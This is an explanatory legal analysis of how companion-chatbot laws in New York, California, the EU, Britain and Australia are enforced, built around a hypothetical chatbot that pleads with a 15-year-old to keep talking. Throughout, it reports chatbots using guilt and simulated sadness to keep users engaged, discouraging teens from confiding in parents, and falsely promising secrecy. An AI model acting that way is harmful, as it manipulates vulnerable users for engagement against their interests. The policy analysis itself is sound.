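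Detecting dependence would be even harder, because there is no agreed point at which it begins. But the provider in the goodnight example can stop the chatbot from pleading with any teenager, without first identifying which ones are dependent. The only effect on teenagers who are not dependent is that they get an ordinary goodnight.

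## Who enforces the rules, and with what penalties

Depending on the law, the right to act against a provider that breaks it may belong to an injured user, a state attorney general, a specialist regulator or a data protection authority. So far, public authorities have acted mainly under general laws on consumer protection and personal data, because most chatbot statutes are so new.

### Users and their families

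California's SB 243 lets anyone who "suffers injury in fact" because of a violation sue for a court order to stop it, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). These remedies add to those in other laws, so a family can sue both under the statute and for negligence.

"Injury in fact" means a real harm to the person suing. California's general unfair competition law also requires that person to have lost money or property, but SB 243 does not, so a user who suffered only distress can at least argue that they qualify to sue. The $1,000 minimum matters most in such cases, since few lawyers will take a case over a small loss that is hard to value. After a death, the actual damages would be far higher than the minimum.

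Individuals have the weakest powers of investigation. They usually cannot demand a company's records until they have sued, and a judge may first have to decide whether the claim can go ahead. Garcia's suit against Character Technologies reached a settlement after about 15 months, without a trial.

Only the attorney general can sue under New York's 2025 law, according to the enacted text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025). The attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 per day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Accounts differ on whether individuals can also sue, probably because an earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), used the same section numbers. The bill's section 1703 would have let people sue if a violation led them to injure themselves, or led someone else to harm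 them physically or financially.

The law firm Fenwick, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, also finds no explicit right for individuals to sue. A lawyer could argue that the statute implies one, because it does not exclude it. New York's law on the most advanced AI models does exclude such a right, in a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. But New York courts are reluctant to infer a private right when the legislature has put a public official in charge of enforcement. A New York family can still sue for negligence and cite a breach of the statute as evidence.

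### What counts as one violation

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 243 has drawn attention because of the size of the claims it might allow. That size depends largely on what counts as a "violation", a term the law does not define.

Suppose a provider knows that 10,000 of its users are minors and never gives them the break reminder that SB 243 requires every three hours. Every day for 30 days, each of them has one session long enough to require one reminder. The table shows what the provider would owe if all 10,000 sued and proved an injury. The last column applies the same counts to New York's second law, assuming each user encountered one banned feature a day.

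| What a court counts as one violation | Number of violations | California SB 243, at $1,000 each | New York's 2026 law, at up to $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's overall failure | 1 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| The failure towards each user | 10,000 | $10 million | $250 million |
| Each day's failure towards each user | 300,000 | $300 million | $7.5 billion |

Counting only one violation in total hardly fits SB 243, which gives every injured person a claim. Counting one violation per user suits a continuing failure, such as having no suicide protocol. A claimant could defend counting each missed reminder separately, because the law requires a new reminder every three hours.

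The injury requirement would shrink these totals. If only 2% of the users sued and proved an injury, the highest California figure would fall from $300 million to $6 million. Courts can also reduce statutory damages that are grossly out of proportion to the harm. New York's figures are maximums, so a judge could impose much less.

New York's 2025 law sets its penalty by the day. On the most natural reading, a company would pay at most $450,000 for 30 days of violations and about $5.5 million for a full year, however many people used its chatbot. Those amounts might worry a start-up but not a company with hundreds of millions of users.

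### State attorneys general

An attorney general can sue without an injured client, and many can act before anyone has been hurt. Most can also demand documents and testimony before suing. New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lets the attorney general seek an order against a company that is "about to" break it. A court can impose penalties and order the company to compensate for damage, hand over its profits from the violation, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot.

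Destroying a trained model could cost a company far more than $25,000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national consumer protection agency, has obtained similar orders in settlements, including one in 2022 over a weight-loss app that collected children's data. The New York law also voids contract terms in which users give up their protection, and makes affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability.

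No one can use those powers until January 2027. The attorneys general who have already sued relied on older laws against unfair or deceptive business conduct, which are standards in Kaplow's terms. An act is typically deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important, and unfair if it causes serious harm that customers cannot easily avoid and that the act's benefits do not outweigh.

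Kentucky, which has no companion chatbot statute, sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under its consumer protection and data privacy laws. The state alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of an app that exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The case had no reported judgment when the company filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had earlier opened an investigation and then widened it to consider criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The parties spent much of the summer disputing which court should hear the civil case. By July, the case was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, and the state wanted it returned to Highlands County, according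 to Breckenridge (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that the court returned the case to state court in September.

Two weeks later, Florida asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by a third party, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. Florida wants it to use general consumer law to control which models OpenAI may build, whereas a court applying a list of prohibited harms would normally order the company to stop the listed conduct.

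Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

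Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had already passed chatbot laws, but these do not take effect until 2027. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told it. Connecticut's list explicitly bans this conduct, but Arizona must persuade a court that it is unfair or deceptive.

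OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, who spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, whom the states are most concerned about. The company also said it wanted industry-wide policies, which is a fair point because nine states are asking different courts for different changes to the same product.

Texas has investigated companion providers but apparently has not yet sued one. In December 2024, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Character.AI and fourteen other companies under state laws on children's online safety and data privacy. In August 2025, he opened a second investigation, under consumer protection law, into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Neither investigation relied on a companion chatbot statute, and Texas was not among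 the twelve states with one.

Large cases can take years. States began suing Meta over its effects on young people in October 2023, and the company settled with nearly all of them in August 2026, when a child who had been 13 at the start was about 16. The settlement was for $18 billion and added safety measures, and the sum is far larger than any in a chatbot case so far.

### The Federal Trade Commission

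The FTC can investigate companies in every state. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, approve characters and earn money from engagement.

The FTC opened its chatbot inquiry under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies are slow. The FTC began one on social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published the report in September 2024. The chatbot inquiry does not appear to have produced a report or a lawsuit so far, although the FTC may use what it learns in a later case.

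If the FTC sued under its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, it usually could not obtain a fine for a first offence. It would first have to get an order against the company and could then seek penalties if the company broke it. The federal law on children's data allows immediate fines, but it covers only children under 13, so it would not protect the 15-year-old in the goodnight example.

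### Specialist regulators

Regulators in Britain, Australia and the European Union can impose or seek much larger sums than New York's daily penalty. Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies, except that small companies face the lower one under the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation and exploitation (Article 5) | National market surveillance authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
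| EU AI Act, failure to disclose AI (Article 50) | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, most serious breaches | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |
| Britain's data protection law, most serious breaches | ICO | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
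| Australia's industry codes | eSafety, through a court | A$49.5 million when the AI companion code began in March 2026 |

The percentages matter only for large companies. Ofcom's 10% exceeds £18 million once a company's revenue passes £180 million, and the AI Act's 7% exceeds €35 million once turnover passes €500 million. Australia's digital duty of care will replace the code's penalties with its own. Rickard's review recommended a maximum of A$50 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

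These bodies can also investigate before anyone complains. Ofcom can demand information, interview staff and inspect premises, and a manager who obstructs it may be committing a crime. If a company ignores Ofcom, a court can order payment firms to stop serving it or internet providers to block its site. Authorities enforcing the AI Act can test a system and order its provider to correct or withdraw it. None appears to have fined a company under Article 5 yet, probably in part because they would have to prove significant harm.

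Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, began by demanding information. In October 2025, it ordered Character Technologies and three smaller companion providers to explain how they protected children, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer. A daily penalty suits a demand for information better than a harmful design, because a company can answer within weeks but may profit from the design for months before a regulator discovers it.

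### Data protection authorities and the Replika fine

Data protection authorities were the first public bodies to act against a companion chatbot. On February 2, 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante cited risks to children and to emotionally vulnerable users, and found that the app did not check ages even when users said they were minors.

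In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It concluded that, when it issued its first order, the company had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had not properly told them about that use and had no effective age checks. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

The Garante issued its emergency order quickly but took another 26 months to impose the fine. It did not have to prove that Replika had made anyone dependent. However, the fine did not require Luka to make Replika less emotionally engaging, so an app that checked ages and explained its use of data could still plead with adults as much as before. The ICO's investigation of Snap's My AI had the same weakness.

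Fast action can also hurt existing users. The Italian order came in the same month as the Replika update that upset many users, and may have contributed to that update. A regulator that wants a companion changed or withdrawn could require notice and support for users, unless the danger is immediate.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The coalition reserved the right to object. Forty-one states and the District of Columbia later opposed the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

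Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company. Attorneys general can usually continue cases that enforce public law, but they cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky could therefore win its case and still have to wait for payment alongside lenders, suppliers and families. Creditors with security over the company's assets are paid before other creditors. In a liquidation, penalties that do not compensate anyone for a loss are usually paid after ordinary debts.

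Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. That sum would pay SB 243's minimum award to about 32,000 people if nobody else had a claim on the money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that more than 2.1 million of the app's American accounts belonged to registered minors, so the money would cover about 1.5% of them. Few of those children would have a valid claim, but a handful of judgments over deaths could use up the same amount.

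The company's records also became an asset for sale. According to the attorneys general, they include private chats and the risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged. The scores were meant to identify people in danger, so a stranger might be able to buy a list of those people. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one bidder was disclosed before the auction, and that this bidder had been created a day before it was selected.

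Under bankruptcy law, a company that has promised customers not to transfer their personal data generally cannot break that promise by selling the data unless the court approves, after an independent ombudsman has examined the sale. The attorneys general pointed to Character.AI's privacy policy, which said the company did not sell personal information. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, adds that a chatbot posing as a therapist told testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me."

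Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18. This only partly answers Jones, who wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data behind them. A model may retain what it learned from children's conversations even after the company has removed them. New York's power to have algorithms destroyed would be a suitable remedy, but it starts in January and applies only to violations of the new law.

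A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often take the business without the seller's debts to the people it harmed. The buyer must still follow the law when running the service, so New York's ban on "unsafe" features would apply to it too. Families who were hurt earlier may get little from either company. Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for minors before the bankruptcy, in 2025, under pressure from parents, lawmakers and lawsuits. The threat of liability probably protected later users better than it compensated earlier ones.

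### Federal efforts to pre-empt state laws

Congress could remove many of these powers by replacing state laws with federal law or barring states from regulating a subject (pre-emption). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding.

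An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for instance because it burdens business in other states. New York's second law appears to have been drafted with that argument in mind, since it treats conduct as wholly outside the state if the user is physically elsewhere. States kept passing chatbot laws after the order, and Newsom and Hochul each signed a second one the following autumn. Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI, although governors acknowledge that the federal government could act more broadly than they can.

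The order also called for a proposed federal law that would replace state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy but leave lawful state protections for children in place. If Congress accepted that exception, most of the rules in New York's and California's second laws would probably survive. Rules that protect adults would be less likely to survive, including New York's 2025 reminders that a companion is not human and the suicide protocols that both states require for every user.

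Federal pre-emption could affect harm lists and open-ended duties differently. The moratorium the Senate rejected exempted some laws that apply to AI and other products alike. A federal law with a similar but broad exemption could override a state's list of forbidden chatbot outputs but leave in place negligence claims and consumer protection suits such as Florida's. The remaining rules would be less precise and harder for companies to predict.

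A federal statute could also displace those general claims if Congress wrote it broadly enough. The Senate version of KOSA would let states give minors greater protection, while the House version, which has no duty of care, would override state laws that relate to its provisions. If Congress passed a bill like the House's and applied it to chatbots, courts would have to decide whether a family's negligence claim "relates to" the federal rules, and a broad reading of that phrase could leave the family with no claim.

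## The same conduct under each kind of rule, and laws that combine them

Federal pre-emption would affect the teenager in the goodnight example only if a state rule covers the chatbot's plea. The table applies seven rules from different jurisdictions to that example, in which a companion chatbot pleads with a 15-year-old every night and the teenager's use triples over three months.

| Rule | Does it cover the plea? | What decides the answer | Missing proof |
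|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | The law does not mention emotional appeals | None would help |
| New York S9051B | Yes, once in force | What the provider knew about the user's age, and whether it checked | The provider's age-check records |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Possibly | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Effects on sleep, school or health, or research on teenagers |
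| Duty of loyalty | Yes, if the provider owes one | Whether a statute or court recognises the duty | What the provider trained the chatbot to maximise |
| British design code | Possibly | Whether the plea depends on the teenager's personal data | How the chatbot uses past conversations |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Probably not | Whether the app is a regulated service | A risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children |
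| Negligence | Possibly | Whether the teenager suffered an injury | The injury and its cause |

An earlier version of California's SB 243 required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That clause would cover a chatbot asking a teenager to stay and talk. The enacted law lacks it, so to challenge this conduct a lawyer would have to find some unrelated breach, such as a missing suicide protocol.

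According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo on New York's S9051B describes this kind of conduct, in which chatbots simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to keep them talking. The plea falls under two entries on the law's list, one on outputs suggesting that the chatbot feels human emotions and one on emotional appeals. Because the law covers "design features", a provider might be able to dismiss a single plea as an accident, but not one repeated every night for three months.

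New York's protection is weaker for a teenager who gets past an age check. A 15-year-old who fools an approved check is neither a known minor nor an unchecked user, so the provider could lawfully keep offering the restricted features until it learned the user's real age. The law's start date of January 1, 2027 may change. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1 and an approval memo that might alter the date.

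For the other rules, the outcome depends largely on who holds the evidence. Article 5 and negligence depend on what happened to this teenager or is likely to happen to others, and a parent could supply some of that evidence from school reports or a doctor's notes. A duty of loyalty and the British design code depend on the company's internal records, which a regulator can demand but a family rarely sees before suing. The evidence may never matter under the Online Safety Act, because the Act probably doesn't cover the app.

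A legislature can also shift the burden of proof. The first version of New York's bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have let injured users sue. If a user did something self-harmful after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The drafters were probably thinking of suicide and self-injury, but a lawyer could have argued that staying up late every night at a chatbot's urging also counted as self-harmful. The final bill contains neither the presumption nor the right to sue.

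### If the user is 35

If the user is 35 instead of 15, New York allows the chatbot to plead if the provider has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. A provider that never checked the user's age breaks the law if its chatbot pleads, even though the user is 35.

The British design code would not protect this user, and the Online Safety Act has no general duty about legal content that might harm adults. Under Article 5, a regulator could no longer rely on the ban on exploiting someone's age. It would have to use the ban on manipulation and prove both that the pleas impaired the user's decisions and that harm occurred or was likely.

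The answer under SB 243 is still no. A duty of loyalty would still cover the plea, because a conflict of interest does not depend on the customer's age. A court might, however, give more weight to an adult's wish to stay. In a negligence case, the provider would argue that an adult can put down the phone. In most American states, a jury can reduce the damages by the share of fault it assigns to the claimant.

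The evidence does not clearly support such a large difference between teenagers and adults. JCOTS found documented emotional harm in both groups but little research on minors in particular. It thinks minors may be more susceptible because of their stage of development. The four-week trials of ChatGPT and of warm chatbots studied adults.

### If the product is a general-purpose assistant

Fewer answers change if the user is 15 but the chatbot is a general-purpose assistant that the teenager first used for homework. New York exempts a research or productivity tool only if it cannot discuss anything else, so the ban on emotional appeals would still apply. The law firm ZwillGen interprets SB 243 as covering any system that can serve a user's social or emotional needs. Under that interpretation, the law would cover the assistant but still not prohibit the plea. Article 5, the design code and negligence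 do not depend on whether the company sells the product as a companion.

The Online Safety Act treats the two products differently. An assistant that searches the web is a regulated search service, while the companion was probably outside the Act. But the duties on search services concern what children might find by searching, so they would probably not cover the assistant's plea for the teenager to stay. A duty of loyalty is less certain to apply to the assistant, because the company could say it never invited the teenager's trust. Three months of the teenager confiding in it every night would weaken that defence under Lange's test.

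JCOTS argues that policy should not distinguish between companions and assistants that people use for company, because the risks come from the language model and from design features that both can share. New York's 2025 law does draw that distinction, and may exempt such assistants even from the duty to say that they are not human. Fraser and colleagues would resolve the doubt by treating them as covered. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that ChatGPT may "act like a friend". Such statements could count against the company under an exemption that depends partly on marketing.

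### Hand's test with invented figures

In a negligence claim, a family would also have to prove that the provider was careless. Under Learned Hand's test, the provider was careless if it failed to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, was less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. All the figures in this example are invented.

A provider has 100,000 teenage users. Replacing the plea with a plain goodnight would cost $200,000 a year in engineering and testing. Each teenager whom the pleas harm suffers a loss of $20,000, which covers treatment and missed schooling. If *P* is the chance that the pleas harm any one user in a year, the expected loss across all users is

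100,000 × *P* × $20,000 = $2 billion × *P*.

The provider must therefore drop the plea if *P* is above 1 in 10,000. The table compares this with a more expensive precaution, monitoring every teenager for signs of dependence. It assumes that either precaution alone would prevent all the harm.

| Assumed value of *P* | Expected loss per year | Must the provider drop the plea ($200,000)? | Must it monitor for dependence instead ($5 million)? |
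|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $40,000 | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 200 | $10 million | Yes | Yes |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. JCOTS found so little causal evidence that one honest expert could choose 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 50,000. The experiments do not settle this, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues measured changes in adults' feelings, not injuries.

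The result also depends on how a jury deals with its doubts. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 50,000. If the jury averages the two, the expected loss is

0.1 × $2 million + 0.9 × $40,000 = $236,000,

which is more than the $200,000 precaution, so the provider was careless. If the jury simply adopts the estimate it thinks more likely, the expected loss is $40,000 and the provider wins. Since the claimant has the burden of proof, the defence would press the jury to choose the likelier estimate.

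The two sides could also dispute *B*. The company might count the revenue it would lose if teenagers spent less time on the app as part of it. A claimant would object that income earned through harmful pleas should not count as a cost of stopping them. The company would have a better argument if ending the pleas took away something users valued, but in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, none of the tactics worked by making the conversation more enjoyable.

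### A general duty with a list as its minimum

A legislature can name the plea in a list and keep a general duty for what the list misses, so that not everything depends on an uncertain probability. California's SB 1119 works roughly this way. From July 2027, providers must take reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs, including claims that the chatbot is capable of emotion, and a chatbot that says it will be lonely may be making such a claim. The steady growth in the teenager's use is not a listed output, but the provider must also assess the risks its chatbot poses to children.

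The July version of the bill required that assessment to cover, among other harms, psychological or emotional harm that was severe and reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This wording partly addresses the Ninth Circuit's objection to the phrase "a child" in California's design code. But requiring the harm to be severe could exclude lost sleep and mild dependence.

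SB 1119 also allows more kinds of lawsuit than New York's second law. Public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters' Digital Democracy website (2026). In the goodnight example, a prosecutor could rely on the listed output without proving that it hurt anyone, but the teenager would need evidence of harm. The bill also requires the lead auditor to certify the results of each safety audit under penalty of perjury.

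Other proposals mix the two kinds of rule differently. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill for legislators, would impose a duty of safe design for features reasonably likely to cause certain harms to minors, including compulsive use and emotional dependence. A federal bill from the Office of Senator Husted (2026) is written as a list, but one entry requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "creating emotional dependency". That entry is in effect a duty of care, because it specifies the result to avoid and lets the provider decide how to avoid it.

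A combined law may also hold up better against a constitutional challenge. A court could strike down a ban on particular words but leave in force a duty to reduce risks through design, or strike down the duty as vague but leave the concrete bans. New York's S9051B has a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court invalidates one part, so the state could lose its ban on chatbots voicing opinions and keep its ban on encouraging secrecy.

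### A list with a catch-all clause

New York's attorney general can add other features to the list by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. For example, providers might replace guilt appeals with hints, so that the chatbot tells a departing teenager it has something to say. Hints of this kind kept adults in the conversation longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but they are not obviously emotional appeals or flattery. The attorney general could ban them for minors after deciding that they simulate companionship. A reward for logging in 30 days in a row would be harder to add, because it neither imitates a relationship nor necessarily deceives anyone.

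A legislature could instead end its list with a phrase such as "any other manipulative technique" and let courts interpret it. That would cover a new tactic from the day a company introduced it, but the company might not know it had broken the law until a court ruled. Courts also tend to interpret general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before them, so the phrase might not cover a reward scheme if it followed a list of only emotional pleas.

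The power to make regulations gives companies more warning and also lets the attorney general clarify existing entries. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". An official example of an acceptable way for a chatbot to say goodnight would help an engineer more than another general definition. But the attorney general has to notice a new tactic before banning it, and a company can change its chatbot much faster than a regulator can change a rule.

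### A duty with a safe harbour

A duty of care for chatbots could include a safe harbour like the one in Britain's Online Safety Act. Its code of practice might recommend age checks, an hourly reminder to take a break and a notice that the chatbot is AI. The provider in the goodnight example could do all three while its chatbot still pleaded every night. A complete safe harbour would protect the provider even if its own records showed that the pleas were keeping teenagers awake.

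If following the code created only a presumption of compliance, a regulator could use those records to rebut the presumption. The company would still have an advantage, because the regulator would have to produce evidence of a specific danger that the code had missed. A presumption would also make an outdated code less harmful, because under a complete safe harbour companies could use a new tactic until the regulator added it to the code.

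### Access and content, relationships, and accountability

Fraser and colleagues classify the existing rules by what they try to control:

- **Limits on access and content**, which they call "locks and blocks", keep some people out or stop a chatbot from producing certain material. Age checks and filters for sexual content are examples.
- **Measures on relationships** address unhealthy patterns between the user and the chatbot, for instance by reminding users that it is not human or directing someone in distress to a person who can help.
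- **Accountability measures** make providers answer for what they do, through complaints procedures, reports to a regulator, or lawsuits.

They argue that good regulation needs all three, and that no regime they studied fully combined them. Australia's industry code was strong on access, content and accountability but had few measures on relationships. They considered OpenAI's own policies the most advanced on relationships, partly because its system could move a user in severe distress to a less emotive model. But those policies were weak on accountability, since OpenAI could abandon them and outsiders could not easily check whether it followed them.

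The two main state laws of 2026 came after that comparison. S9051B has age checks, content bans and an unusually long list of restrictions on relationships. It does less for accountability. The attorney general can sue and must run a complaints website, but providers do not have to assess risks, publish reports or undergo audits. SB 1119 comes closer to the combination Fraser and colleagues recommend, with time limits, restrictions on how the chatbot relates to a child, and independent audits. Lecher reports that it also requires providers to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which makes one of OpenAI's voluntary measures compulsory.

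Fraser and colleagues think that even a complete set of such measures would be insufficient, because it would address only particular risks and leave the provider's power over users largely intact. They compare emotional dependence to pollution because the company keeps the income from longer use while users, families and public services bear much of the burden. They also point out that many areas of law place extra obligations on those who benefit from others' reliance.

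Their remedy is a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Specific rules would remain for known risks, but following them would not be enough to meet the duty. The proposal is still a sketch, and it combines two tests that can lead to different results. In the goodnight example, a court would need evidence of foreseeable harm to find a lack of care, but not to find that the plea was against the teenager's interests.

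The idea that following specific rules is not always enough has precedent in American courts, which generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it. A Californian provider that complies with SB 243 may therefore still face a negligence suit. Britain's complete safe harbour is unusually generous by comparison.

### Knowing when a company has complied

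Companies can reply that they would then never know when they had done enough. A provider might follow every published rule, consult child psychologists and test its chatbot carefully, and a jury might still hold it liable years later for a harm nobody had identified at release. Insurers would struggle to price that risk, and a small company might not survive one large judgment. A cautious provider could exclude teenagers, which is the overcorrection ITIF fears from a duty of loyalty.

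The objection is serious, but part of the uncertainty comes from the penalties rather than the breadth of the duty. The Business Council complained that an earlier version of S9051B created "unquantifiable litigation risk", even though that version was a list. The Council was complaining about private lawsuits, punitive damages (which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim) and orders to give up profits. The legislature removed the private lawsuits and punitive damages and kept most of the list.

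A legislature could limit the consequences of a general duty in a similar way. If a company had followed every specific rule, a regulator could still order it to change its product when a new risk appeared, but the company would owe penalties or damages only if it had known of the risk or ignored clear evidence. A company that followed the rules in good faith could not be sure of keeping all its features, but it would not face unlimited liability for its past conduct. However, some injured users would receive no compensation because the company had no warning of the risk.

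Such a limit would also give companies a reason not to study how their chatbots affect people, so it would have to come with a duty to look for harm. In the goodnight example, the provider could begin by comparing how long teenagers stay after a plea with how long they stay after an ordinary goodnight. That would not involve the constant analysis of users' emotions that China's draft rules would require, and once the provider had the results, it could no longer claim not to know the pleas' effect.
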